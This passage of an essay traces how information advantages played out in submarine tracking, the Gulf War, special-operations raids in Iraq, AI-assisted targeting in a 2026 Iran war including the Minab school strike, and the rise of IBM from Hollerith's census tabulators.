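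On this evidence, the tracking lead probably put Yankee submarines on patrol at serious risk for about a decade. It fell far short of a decisive strategic advantage because too many Soviet weapons were beyond its reach. It may still have been dangerous. Ross points out that a government that doubts its forces would survive has reason to fire early or build more weapons, so better tracking can make nuclear war more likely even if neither side could win.

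### Whether newer sensors make submarines easier to find

Some recent writers expect the old advantage to return on a larger scale. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) argues that sensors everywhere, combined with analysis of huge amounts of data, could expose even submarines and mobile missiles. *AI, drone ships and new sensors* (City St George's, 2025) suggests that by the 2030s sensors may make the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies.

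The more detailed studies count against the claim that AI could undo deterrence. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improved detection, and the gain was "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

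Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) explains why better processing has limits. Searching a large, noisy ocean means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a faint signal is a submarine. At a million decisions an hour, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would produce 240 false contacts a day. Making the algorithm less sensitive reduces false contacts but causes it to miss more submarines. Better algorithms improve this trade-off, but Stefanick doubts they can make up for quieter submarines and noisier seas. Passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking, and in 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. Climate change may shorten the ranges further. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that they contracted in simulations of most of the areas it studied in the North Atlantic and western Pacific.

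New sensors can also help the side that is hiding. Russia and China still keep their missile submarines close to home, where they can install and maintain equipment more easily than a distant enemy can. The United States has fewer attack submarines to send after them, with 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985.

Stefanick's case is strongest for sound, where the physical limits are well understood, and weaker for searches that combine many kinds of information. The *Batfish* operation, for example, began with satellites and Norwegian intelligence before any hydrophone picked up the Yankee. But a warning that a submarine is leaving port does not reveal where it will be a week later, and a disarming attack would require knowing the location of every submarine at once.

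## Combining intelligence to find targets: Iraq and after

Intelligence fusion means combining intercepted messages, images, informants' reports and captured documents quickly enough to act on the result. The Submarine Tracking Room did this for the Atlantic convoys. On land there is often less time, because a bomb-maker can leave a house within the hour. Since 1991 the United States has fought opponents that had far fewer sensors and computers than it did, so these wars are a good test of how much fusion achieves when the information lead is very large.

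### The Gulf War and the idea of information supremacy

In January 1991 a coalition led by the United States attacked the Iraqi army that had occupied Kuwait. Six weeks of bombing crippled Iraq's air defences and destroyed key parts of its command network. Ground troops then reached Kuwait City within three days. The coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, or about one in 3,300, which was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War. The most accurate published forecast of casualties had been three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

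Many American planners concluded that a "revolution in military affairs" had begun. They expected precise air and missile strikes to dominate future wars, and thought the side that won the struggle for information would win the war. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, predicted in the mid-1990s that information superiority would become a central concern for commanders, because precision strikes depend on well-connected forces. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) cites this prediction to support its argument that analysing data faster and better than an enemy is now critical to military superiority.

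In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the defence analyst Stephen Biddle argued that the planners had misread the war. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them belonged to units that fought back. By comparison, the whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. The Coalition still had to fight a ground battle after finding and bombing targets from the air, and Biddle asked why the Iraqis had killed so few people in it.

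The best-documented engagement took place on 26 February near a map line called 73 Easting. Three troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment, each about the size of a company, drove through a sandstorm into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force. The leading troop, with nine tanks and twelve lighter Bradley vehicles, hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle the Americans had destroyed 113 armoured vehicles, and Iraqi fire had killed one American and destroyed one Bradley.

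American tanks had thermal sights, which detect heat, so their crews could see through the sandstorm and the Iraqi gunners could not. Iraqi mistakes made this very small-scale information advantage far more useful. The Iraqis had piled loose sand around their vehicles instead of digging them into the ground. On the flat desert, the piles made each position visible from thousands of metres away, and American shells went straight through them. The Iraqi observation posts also failed to warn the main force. Many Iraqi crews were outside their tanks when the shooting started, and some ran for the air-raid shelters because after weeks of bombing they expected attacks only from the air.

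The Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army had reconstructed the battle minute by minute in a computer simulation, so Biddle could change one condition and run the battle again.

| American advantages | Iraqi errors | US vehicles lost in simulation |
|---|---|---:|
| All | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| All | Poor positions only | about 2 |
| All | No warning only | 5 |
| All | Neither | almost 50 |
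| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions only | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
| All, but in a strung-out formation | Poor positions and no warning | more than 25 |

If the Iraqis had avoided both errors, the Americans would have lost more than 70 per cent of their 68 vehicles, even with every technical advantage, including some of the world's best sensors. The Iraqis could have avoided the errors with shovels and a one-word radio message. A properly dug-in tank stays below ground level until its crew sees a target, so thermal sights have nothing to detect at long range, and the two sides meet at a distance where both can see.

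Biddle's results also partly support the people he was criticising. Correcting one error would barely have helped the Iraqis, since American losses stayed at five or fewer. Few armies avoid every serious mistake, so a side with much better sensors may quite often win with few losses. Biddle accepted this and expected similar victories over similarly unskilled enemies, but he objected to planning on such victories because no country controls how well its opponents fight.

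Others had attributed the Coalition's low losses to Iraqi weakness alone. The political scientist John Mueller wrote that "the Americans gave a war and no one showed up". That was true of many conscripts at the border, but the Republican Guard brigade at 73 Easting fired on the Americans at close range and counterattacked after dark. Biddle also doubted that poor skills were enough to explain the result. The British had faced a badly outclassed Italian army in North Africa in 1941, and their loss rate was still at least ten times higher than the Coalition's. This comparison is less convincing, because nobody can measure how the Italian and Iraqi armies, fifty years apart, compared in skill.

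The US Marines' low losses are harder to explain with Biddle's simulation. Removing thermal sights in the simulation increased losses eightfold, but the Marines fought mostly in 1960s tanks without them and still lost very few. Biddle argued that the Coalition had many advantages and the Iraqis made many kinds of mistake, so different units won in different ways. The Marines, for instance, could destroy tanks whose crews had abandoned them for fear of aircraft. He may be right, but the simulation can't confirm his explanation because it covered only one battle and two Iraqi mistakes.

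### How each raid in Iraq led to the next

The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and was soon fighting an insurgency. The most disruptive insurgent group was al-Qaeda in Iraq, led by Abu Musab al-Zarqawi. It depended on many mid-level organisers who made bombs, moved money and ran local cells, and it had no central headquarters whose loss would have stopped it.

The job of finding them went to a special operations unit, Task Force 714, which Stanley McChrystal commanded from October 2003. Its soldiers were already very good at raids but made little use of what they found. According to the Modern War Institute's *Rapid and Radical Adaptation in Counterinsurgency*, captured electronic media piled up in storage rooms while raiding teams waited days for a new lead. In April 2004 the task force carried out only ten operations against Zarqawi's network.

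That summer one of McChrystal's subordinates, Colonel Bennet Sacolick, showed him a slide with the words "find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze". Finding a target means identifying a person or place worth raiding, and fixing it means establishing where it is at a given moment. The raiding team finishes the target by capturing or killing. Exploitation means questioning the prisoners and copying their documents, phones and computers, and analysis turns that material into names and addresses for another raid. McChrystal moved the task force's main effort from the raid to exploitation and analysis.

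He increased the interrogation staff from about a dozen to more than a hundred. In 2003 the task force could use one Predator drone and one helicopter with a camera, and it later had dozens of aircraft. It bought satellite capacity to send captured files to Washington, where specialists could discuss them with the teams within hours. Staff from the CIA, the National Security Agency and other agencies worked alongside the soldiers, and by 2007 thousands of people in up to 72 places joined a daily video briefing.

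In the same year the National Security Agency introduced the Real Time Regional Gateway in Iraq. The system combined intercepts with satellite images, reports from the ground and material from raids, and processed them inside the country. Grossman and Goldman report that this cut the time for information to reach soldiers from days or weeks to hours or even minutes. The task force had already similarly shortened its own cycle by the end of 2005, and its teams could use what they found in one house to raid another before dawn.

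*The Irreducible Minimum* (Shultz 2018) reports that the task force carried out 18 raids in August 2004, about one every other night, and 300 in August 2006, about ten a night. A presentation by the McChrystal Group (2014), the general's consulting firm, has the same figures. Both sources take them from McChrystal, so they do not confirm each other, but the Modern War Institute also puts the peak at more than 300 operations a month.

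A faster cycle can produce this kind of growth even if the intelligence from each raid is no better. Suppose every raid yields enough information for *R* more raids, and one turn of the cycle takes *c* days. If the task force starts with *N*₀ raids per cycle, the number after *t* days is

N(t) = N₀ × R^(t/c)

If *R* is 1.05, the number of raids grows by 16 per cent in a month with a ten-day cycle and more than quadruples with a one-day cycle.

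The actual number of raids doubled about every six months between the two Augusts. Not all of this growth was compounding, because Washington was also supplying more aircraft and analysts. The growth then stopped. McChrystal's successor, William McRaven, recalled a steady 300 raids a month from 2006 to 2009, although Shultz also writes that the task force needed only two or three raids a night during 2009 because the insurgents had become less active. The published accounts do not explain why the number stopped at 300. The limit was probably the supply of trained teams and helicopters, which could not increase as quickly as the number of leads.

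### Raids, reinforcements and local alliances

Despite the increase in raids, violence rose before it fell. American forces killed Zarqawi in June 2006 and reached 300 raids a month in August. Violent incidents across Iraq rose from more than 1,400 a week in September to nearly 1,800 in the summer of 2007, then dropped steeply to fewer than 200 a week by the end of 2009.

McChrystal told Shultz that his team leaders had sensed the enemy "cracking" by the end of 2006, while the violence was still growing. Attrition does take time to show, and the raids aimed to remove organisers faster than the group could train new ones. Later, intercepted messages and interrogations also pointed to a group in decline. But Shultz relied heavily on interviews with the task force's own commanders, who were judging the success of work that mattered greatly to them.

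At about the same time, Sunni tribes and many former insurgents turned against al-Qaeda in the Awakening, which began in Anbar province in 2006. In January 2007 President George W. Bush also announced the "surge", which sent about 30,000 more troops to Iraq and spread them among small bases to protect civilians.

In *Testing the Surge*, Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro (2012) compared explanations for the fall in violence in Iraq in 2007, using 193,264 military records of violent incidents and interviews with 70 officers. They concluded that the surge and the Awakening depended on each other. The tribes' revolt would probably not have spread far enough without American protection, and the reinforcements would have faced too many insurgents if the tribes had not revolted. Together they helped reduce monthly American deaths from 126 in May 2007 to 23 in December. The study mentioned the raids on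 insurgent leaders only in a footnote and did not test their effect, so it cannot show that the raids were unimportant.

Researchers also disagree about when the violence began to fall. Minkov and Tikuisis, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, used the same type of incident records and found that violence had generally peaked before the surge. If they are right, the reinforcements deserve less credit, and earlier causes such as the raids and the first tribal alliances may deserve more. Their finding is hard to reconcile with the national totals Shultz reports, which peaked in mid-2007. Conditions varied widely between provinces, however. In Anbar, attacks fell from 450 in the first week of January 2007 to about 150 a week four months later.

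The alliances were also a source of intelligence. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, the Sunnis who changed sides revealed the identities, locations and methods of those who kept fighting. Part of what the Americans learned in 2007 therefore came from a political bargain, and better sensors or computers would not have produced it. The raids probably helped to weaken al-Qaeda in Iraq, but violence rose for a year after August 2006, which suggests that the raids could not have pacified the country without the tribes and the extra troops.

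### The insurgents' return

In 2010 American and Iraqi forces killed or captured 26 insurgent leaders, including the top two. General Raymond Odierno, the American commander in Iraq, spoke of an "irreducible minimum" of insurgent activity that would remain even after a very successful campaign. The last American troops went home in December 2011, and the task force left too.

The kind of information that the alliances had supplied began to reach the insurgents instead. More than 90,000 Sunnis had joined the Awakening's militias, and the Iraqi government had planned to reward them with jobs in the security forces, but fewer than 10,000 got one. Hundreds seem to have joined the insurgents by late 2010, and others helped them in secret while still drawing government pay. A former Awakening leader warned that these men gave al-Qaeda a "database" of targets it had not been able to reach before.

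The group rebuilt itself and eventually took the name Islamic State. In 2014 it seized much of Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, and in six days of fighting routed 30,000 soldiers and 30,000 federal police. Critics of President Barack Obama blame the American withdrawal, while his defenders blame Iraq's prime minister, Nuri al-Maliki, who had filled the army's senior posts with loyalists. Shultz thinks both accounts contain some truth and that the United States should have stayed to broker a political settlement. McChrystal had warned that al-Qaeda in Iraq could re-emerge until someone dealt with the political causes of the war.

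The American lead in Iraq ended when the Americans left, unlike the leads in codebreaking and submarine tracking. The insurgents survived until then without acquiring anything like the task force's system or finding a good countermeasure to it, though many began sleeping in suicide vests to avoid capture.

### Project Maven and the war with Iran

American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than analysts could watch. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to have AI search the footage first. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The project's best-known product is a software platform, the Maven Smart System.

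CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how a strike proceeds. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepts and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around a possible target, and a person checks the label. The system then lists the aircraft or missiles that could hit the target, ranked by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the attack and watches the result, all in the same program. Staff previously copied this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

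In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to match the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the clearest public measure of how many staff the software saves, but the exercises had no real enemy hiding or planting false signals.

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was a much larger test. According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that the United States and Israel together hit significantly more targets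 per day at the start of the war than were hit in any other campaign in recent decades.

It is unclear how much of this pace was due to AI. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), officials said, either publicly or to Klare, that Maven identified priority targets and helped to choose weapons. But hitting 1,000 targets also takes a huge stock of missiles and bombs, and the aircraft and ships to launch them. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how well Maven had performed.

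### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reported that Iran put the death toll at 168 or more.

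The United States already had the information that could have prevented the attack. The building had once been part of a military site, and the target database still listed it that way. An American analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed but recorded this in a tool with no link to the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed a note saying one was a school*. Staff later reviewed the site several times without correcting the entry, using images that were seven years old. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

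Accounts of the AI's role have changed. In March 2026, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted sources who attributed the error to people. In September, officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on Palantir's system was one of several preventable failures. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it.

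These accounts are compatible. People failed to check the site, some of them apparently because they thought the software was checking it. Haste may also have mattered. Three sources told CNN that officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. David Petraeus, who had commanded the surge in Iraq, said he believed that a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes's *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

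A human decision is a weak safeguard at this speed. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many people share the work and planners prepare some targets long in advance, but someone still has to check a recent image of every site. Faster targeting also leads to more strikes based on old errors. If one entry in a thousand on a target list were badly out of date, a force that struck 100 targets would probably not hit any of the outdated ones, but one that struck 13,000 would hit about 13. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as such tools become routine, armed forces may give up human consideration for speed.

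Stanley argues that people and machines checking each other's work will eventually make fewer mistakes than either would alone. That is plausible, and Maven could have helped in Minab if someone had connected it to the analyst's tool and set it to compare old images with new ones.

### Adoption by opponents

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, claims that a system that cuts the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. His claim resembles those made by advocates of information supremacy in the 1990s, and the public evidence for it is no better than it was for theirs. The number of targets struck measures effort, not results, as did the number of raids in Iraq in 2006, when the violence was getting worse. Nobody has published an estimate of how the war with Iran would have gone without Maven.

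The war in Ukraine shows how opponents respond when both sides can adapt. Russia jammed the radio links that Ukrainian pilots used to steer their drones, and Ukraine responded with image-recognition software. The pilot selects a target while the drone is still outside the jammed area, and the software follows that patch of the picture and steers the drone into the target. Expensive weapons have used this technique since the 1970s, but it has become cheaper, and an American start-up, Auterion, is now working with a Ukrainian manufacturer to mass-produce drones that have it. Grossman and Goldman note that Russia also uses such methods in its drones.

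They also argue that an armed force needs only a model that is good enough for the job and properly connected to its weapons, not the most advanced one. If so, a lead in AI models alone may give little advantage in targeting. The American military buys its models from companies that also sell to the public. Until 2026 Maven's language models came from Anthropic, which refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk and made agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX.

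Replacing the model is easier than rebuilding everything around it, though Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that fitting a new model into classified networks takes a lot of work. A rival would need its own satellites, intercepts and target files, and software to join them, all of which take years to build. The United States has not finished joining its own systems. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its plan for linking sensors and commanders across the armed forces, and that restrictive data-sharing rules were hindering the effort.

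## Punched-card census tabulation and the rise of IBM

In 1890, the US census office rented machines from the engineer Herman Hollerith to count the population with punched cards. Austria was using the same machines a year later. Hollerith's company, which became International Business Machines (IBM), kept its lead far longer than the census office did and dominated the market for data-processing equipment for decades. The Pentagon is now in a similar position to the census office, because it buys its AI models from companies that also sell to other customers.

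### The backlog after the 1880 census

Clerks compiled the 1880 census by making tally marks in small squares and adding up the marks. They went through the returns again for each new set of tables. A device that held several tally sheets close together sped up the work, but according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Tabulation and Processing*, the clerks did not finish until 1887. Jordan's *A Survey of Punched Card Development* (1956) reports a fear that the 1890 results would be worthless by the time they were ready.

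The population was growing by about a quarter each decade, but the demand for detail was growing faster. The 1870 census sorted people into 25 age groups, while the 1880 census used more than 100 single years of age. The census also divided people of each age by sex and into native white, foreign white and "colored", so 100 ages gave 100 × 2 × 3 = 600 totals for every area.

Even so, the office left many answers uncounted. It had asked 50 million people whether they were married but never counted how many were. In *An Electric Tabulating System* (1889), Hollerith blamed a lack of funds. He had worked on the 1880 census, where John Shaw Billings, who ran its vital statistics, suggested that a machine could do the counting.

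### How Hollerith's machines worked

Hollerith's system gave each person a card of about 3¼ by 6⅝ inches with 288 possible positions for holes. A hole in one position meant the person was white, and a hole in another meant black. Combinations of two holes could stand for hundreds of occupations. A clerk pressed a stylus into the right place on a labelled template, and a linked punch made a hole at the matching point on the card. Everyone in a district had the same district code, so another machine punched that code into five or six cards at once.

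A second clerk then placed the cards one at a time in a press fitted with spring-loaded pins. Where the card had a hole, a pin passed through into a small cup of mercury and completed an electric circuit, which moved the hand of a dial forward by one. The card held back the other pins. The U.S. Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine* reports 40 dials, so one card could add to the totals for men, immigrants and farmers at once. A bell rang to signal that the machine had read the card.

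The machine could also count combinations of traits by using relays, which are switches that let one electric current control another. For example, the relays could be wired so that a dial moved only when a card had the holes for married, white and male.

A sorting table beside Hollerith's tabulating machine had about 24 compartments with spring lids. When the machine read a card, one lid opened and the clerk dropped the card inside. An operator could sort the cards into 20 age groups this way and then run each group through the machine, whose 40 dials would give 800 totals in all. Hollerith said in *The Electrical Tabulating Machine*, a paper read to the Royal Statistical Society in London in 1894, that the 62 million cards of the 1890 census had gone through the machines only four times.

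The machine's wiring caught some mistakes. If a clerk forgot to record whether an adult male immigrant was a citizen, the machine rejected the card. It also rejected a Boston card mixed in with New York cards. It could not detect a plausible error, such as "citizen" punched in place of "alien". The machine could count but could not add up quantities such as acres or wages, according to Columbia University Computing History's *Hollerith 1890 Census Tabulator and the evolution of the IBM punch card*, though Hollerith's later models could.

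### The St Louis trial

Before choosing a system for the 1890 census, officials had three contestants process the 1880 returns of 10,491 people in St Louis. They had to transfer the answers from the census forms, then prepare tables from them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* gives the times for each stage.

| Contestant | Recording the data (hours) | Preparing tables (hours) | Total (hours) |
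|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hollerith | 72.5 | 5.5 | 78 |
| Second contestant | 100.5 | 55.5 | 156 |
| Third contestant | 144.5 | 44.5 | 189 |

The Census Bureau dates the trial to 1888. Jordan describes a commission that tested the systems in the summer of 1889 and reported in November. The later date is more likely, because *The Hollerith Method of Statistical Tabulation*, published in Frank Leslie's Illustrated Newspaper in October 1889, described the system as still under consideration.

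Hollerith prepared the tables eight times as fast as the quicker rival at that stage (44.5 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 8.1). But over the whole job he was only twice as fast as the second contestant:

(100.5 + 55.5) ÷ (72.5 + 5.5) = 2.0

Recording the data took up 93 per cent of Hollerith's time, because clerks still had to read every form and punch every card by hand. Even if his machine had prepared the tables instantly, the ratio would have risen only to about 2.15 (156 ÷ 72.5). Hollerith explained in his 1889 paper that the first results would depend on how many clerks there were and how fast they punched.

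The trial understates the machine's value in one respect, since clerks needed to punch the cards only once and could count them again and again. Suppose that every further set of tables took each contestant as long as the first. For *k* sets, Hollerith's advantage over the second contestant would be

(100.5 + 55.5k) ÷ (72.5 + 5.5k)

This is 2.0 for one set and about 5.1 for ten, and it approaches 10 as *k* grows. The machine helped offices that wanted hundreds of combinations far more than those that wanted only a simple count, which had little use for it.

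Punching remained the larger task in the real census. According to the Census Bureau, a clerk punched about 500 cards a day, so 62 million cards required about 124,000 clerk-days. The Computer History Museum's *Making Sense of the Census* estimates that an average operator could run about 7,000 cards a day through a tabulator, so four passes would have taken around 35,000 operator-days. The Census Bureau also says an experienced operator could process 80 cards a minute. At that rate, 7,000 cards would take less than an hour and a half, so that speed must have been possible only in short bursts.

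### What the machines saved in 1890

Estimates of the time saved vary widely. *The First Electric Census, Brought to You by the Hollerith Tabulator*, an article from the Washington public broadcaster WETA, cites figures from a month and a half to three years. The Census Bureau reports that it completed publication 18 months sooner than for the 1880 census. The Library of Congress' *The Power of the Punch Card* gives tabulation times of eight years for 1880 and two and a half for 1890, which implies a saving of five and a half years.

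Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, since a census office can finish the basic population count, the detailed tables and the last printed volume years apart. The 1890 census had more people to count and more tables to fill, so the dates alone understate the improvement in speed. But the office also had far more money than in 1880, and some of the speed may have come from hiring more clerks. The 18-month figure is the most useful because it compares the same event in both censuses, but it cannot isolate the effect of the machines.

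The claims about cost savings are weaker. WETA repeats an estimate that the machines cut processing costs by $5 million. The entire 1880 census, including the enumerators, cost $5.8 million. Hollerith calculated in 1889 that doing the 1890 office work by the old methods would cost about $3.1 million, which is less than the claimed saving. The estimate makes sense only as the cost of producing all the 1890 tables by hand, which Congress would probably not have paid for.

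The 1890 census as a whole cost $11,547,000, about twice as much as the 1880 census, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Facts by Decade*. The cost per person rose from about 11.5 cents to 18.3 cents. The bureau states elsewhere that the count finished "far under budget", which is hard to reconcile with these figures because Congress had originally set a limit of $6.4 million, excluding printing. The tabulation may have come in under its own share of the budget even though the census as a whole went over.

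Officials used most of the new capacity to learn more about the population. For the first time they could report how many Americans were single, married or widowed, and they could separate native-born people with immigrant parents from those with native parents. They also learned how many Civil War veterans of each age were still alive, which helped the government forecast a pension bill that Hollerith put at about £35 million a year.

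### How quickly other users caught up

The United States was only briefly ahead of other governments. *When SSB went electric*, Andersen's history of Norway's statistical office, reports that Austria used Hollerith's system for a census in 1891. The head of the Norwegian office saw the machines at the Chicago World's Fair in 1893, had one on trial by the following spring and used them for the 1900 census. Britain, Germany, France, Russia and Italy were also customers, according to an essay by the historian Jeffrey Yost for MN Computing History. None of these governments had to steal or reinvent the technology, because Hollerith was keen to sell it to them.

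A country with cheap clerks had less reason to buy punched-card machines. India could do much of the machines' work by employing more people. At the 1894 meeting in London, J. A. Baines, who had run the census of India, said he had often wished for the machine. But he had been able to recruit a large educated staff at short notice, and his census had cost less per head than almost any other country's.

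The United States would have found it hard to turn even a longer lead into an advantage over other countries. A faster census might have improved American laws or pension forecasts, but it did not make an Austrian or Norwegian census less useful to its own government.

The census office soon found that it depended on its supplier, Hollerith. He had applied for his patent, *Art of Compiling Statistics*, in June 1887 and received it in January 1889. He founded the Tabulating Machine Company in 1896 and raised his rents for the 1900 census to what the Census Bureau calls "an intolerably high level". The bureau became a permanent agency in 1902 and decided to develop its own machines. The 1889 patent expired in 1906, and by 1907 the bureau was planning new equipment for the 1910 census.

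James Powers, an engineer whom the bureau hired for this work, designed a punching machine with 240 keys. An operator set up a whole card, checked it and then punched all the holes with one press of a pedal. This mattered because punching was the slowest step and the source of most errors. The bureau had 300 of the machines made but let Powers patent the inventions, and in 1911 he left to start the Powers Accounting Machine Company. Public money had helped to end one firm's monopoly on the equipment and create a private competitor, and the bureau was again one of many customers.

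### Why IBM stayed ahead of Powers

Also in 1911, the financier Charles Flint merged Hollerith's company with makers of scales and time clocks. Thomas J. Watson, a former sales manager at National Cash Register, took charge in 1914, and the firm adopted the name IBM in 1924.

In 1914 Powers introduced a tabulator that printed its results, an important advantage over Hollerith's machines, which showed totals on dials that clerks had to copy out. IBM's predecessor didn't introduce a printing tabulator until six years later. The New York Edison Company had refused to use punched cards without a printed record. With the Powers printer, it could balance its customer deposit accounts on the first day of the month instead of the fifteenth, with about half the clerical work.

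Nothing in the commercial record supports the Census Bureau's statement that Powers's firm was "soon the most successful automatic tabulation company on the market". Jordan found that most of the tabulating machines sold during the First World War came from its older competitor, in business since 1896. For 1925 he estimated Powers's profit at $1 million to $2 million, against $4.5 million for IBM. The Powers figure is rough, because he got it by subtracting the profits of other companies in a later merger, but even the top of the range is less than half of IBM's. The bureau's statement may reflect the quality of Powers's machines, or the success of those the bureau itself had commissioned.

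IBM responded to competition by buying or copying its rivals' technology. Around 1920 it acquired the patents of a third firm, Peirce, whose cards carried printing as well as holes. In the same period it faced a glut of used machines from the war, identical to those it was making, and survived by developing better models, including its own printer. Powers joined seven other businesses in 1927 to form Remington Rand. The Depression began two years later, before the managers had separated the useful parts of the merger from the useless ones.

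| Period | Measure | IBM | Powers / Remington Rand |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1925 | Annual net profit | $4.5 million | $1–2 million (estimate) |
| 1930s | Share of tabulating machine market | about 80% | about 15% |
| Mid-1930s | Share of punched-card sales | 81% | 19% |
| 1951 | Share of punched-card business | about 90% | not given |

The machine shares come from Yost, the card shares from the US Supreme Court, and the 1951 figure from History of Computer Communications, an online history of the industry.

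In 1928 IBM introduced an 80-column card that held far more than the 45-column cards then in use and became a dominant standard. A company with millions of records on one type of card, and staff trained to handle them, would find it expensive to change suppliers. Watson kept expanding IBM during the Depression while Remington Rand laid off workers. When Congress created Social Security in 1935, the government needed to keep records on a vast number of workers, and IBM was ready to supply the machines.

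### Leases, tied cards and the 1936 judgment

The Computer History Museum's *The Punched Card's Pedigree* explains that IBM nearly always leased its machines, rather than selling them, for a monthly fee that included maintenance. Customers avoided a large upfront payment, and IBM collected a steady income. Leasing also kept old machines from second-hand dealers, who might have undercut the price of new ones.

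Customers who rented IBM's tabulating machines also had to buy their cards from IBM, and the lease ended if they used any other maker's cards. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *International Business Machines Corporation v. United States* (1936), IBM sold 3 billion cards a year. Over the previous decade, its receipts had averaged $9.7 million a year from machines and $3.2 million from cards, so cards brought in about a quarter of the combined total.

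IBM and its competitors had also agreed to use this type of lease and not to sell cards to one another's customers. The manufacturers consented to cancel that agreement, but IBM defended the lease itself. It argued that a badly made card could cause a false electrical contact and give a wrong result, which customers would blame on the machine. The risk was real, but IBM already let the government make its own cards in return for 15 per cent more rent, which suggests that other makers could meet the standard and that the restriction was mainly about money.

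The court ruled against IBM, finding that the leases tended to create a monopoly. The ruling had little visible effect on IBM's position. Its share of the business was higher in 1951 than in the 1930s, and Yost reports that in the early 1950s cards still provided 20 per cent of its revenue and 30 per cent of its profits. Customers could buy cards elsewhere, but by then IBM had the factories, the standard and the sales force, and there were few other suppliers.

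### From tabulators to computers

Electronic computers could have ended IBM's lead because they did not need punched cards to store data, and IBM was not the first to sell them to business and government. In 1951 the Census Bureau installed UNIVAC I, which could tabulate 4,000 items a minute, about twice as many as the best electromechanical machines. Remington Rand had bought the inventors' company in 1950.

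IBM delivered its first computer in 1953. It had expected the design and prototype to cost $3 million and the whole programme three or four times as much, which made this the most expensive project in its history. Profits from tabulating machines helped pay for it. Yost argues that the older business also gave IBM a worldwide base of customers and salespeople who already knew them. According to MN Computing History's *IBM in the Computer Era*, IBM had more than 60 per cent of the computer market by about 1960 and later well above 70 per cent. It also built computer networks, including one for airline reservations.

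IBM's advantage compounded more clearly than any of the military leads. IBM used the income and customers from one generation of machines to win the next, even when a rival had reached the market first. The punched-card business lasted longer than IBM's managers expected. In 1955 a government lawyer recorded a prediction, attributed to Watson's son and successor, that no card-operated accounting machines would be in use within five years. IBM earned more from punched-card equipment than from computers until 1963.

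The Justice Department had sued IBM again in January 1952 for monopolising the tabulating industry. The case ended in January 1956 without a trial or any admission of guilt, in a consent decree, which is a settlement that a court can enforce. Under the U.S. District Court's *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956), IBM had to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease, on terms that did not favour leasing. It also had to:

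- license its existing patents on cards and card-making machinery free of charge, and its other data-processing patents for a reasonable fee
- supply parts and repair manuals to outsiders
- give up any card-making capacity above half the national total after seven years, unless it could satisfy the court that this was unnecessary

The government insisted that the decree cover computers as well as tabulators. The Justice Department's *U.S. Preliminary Statement of Issues* (1995) describes reports from 1955 that IBM was already selling computers with the "tactics which gave it a monopoly in the tabulating field". Officials feared that a decree limited to tabulators would be obsolete before it took effect.

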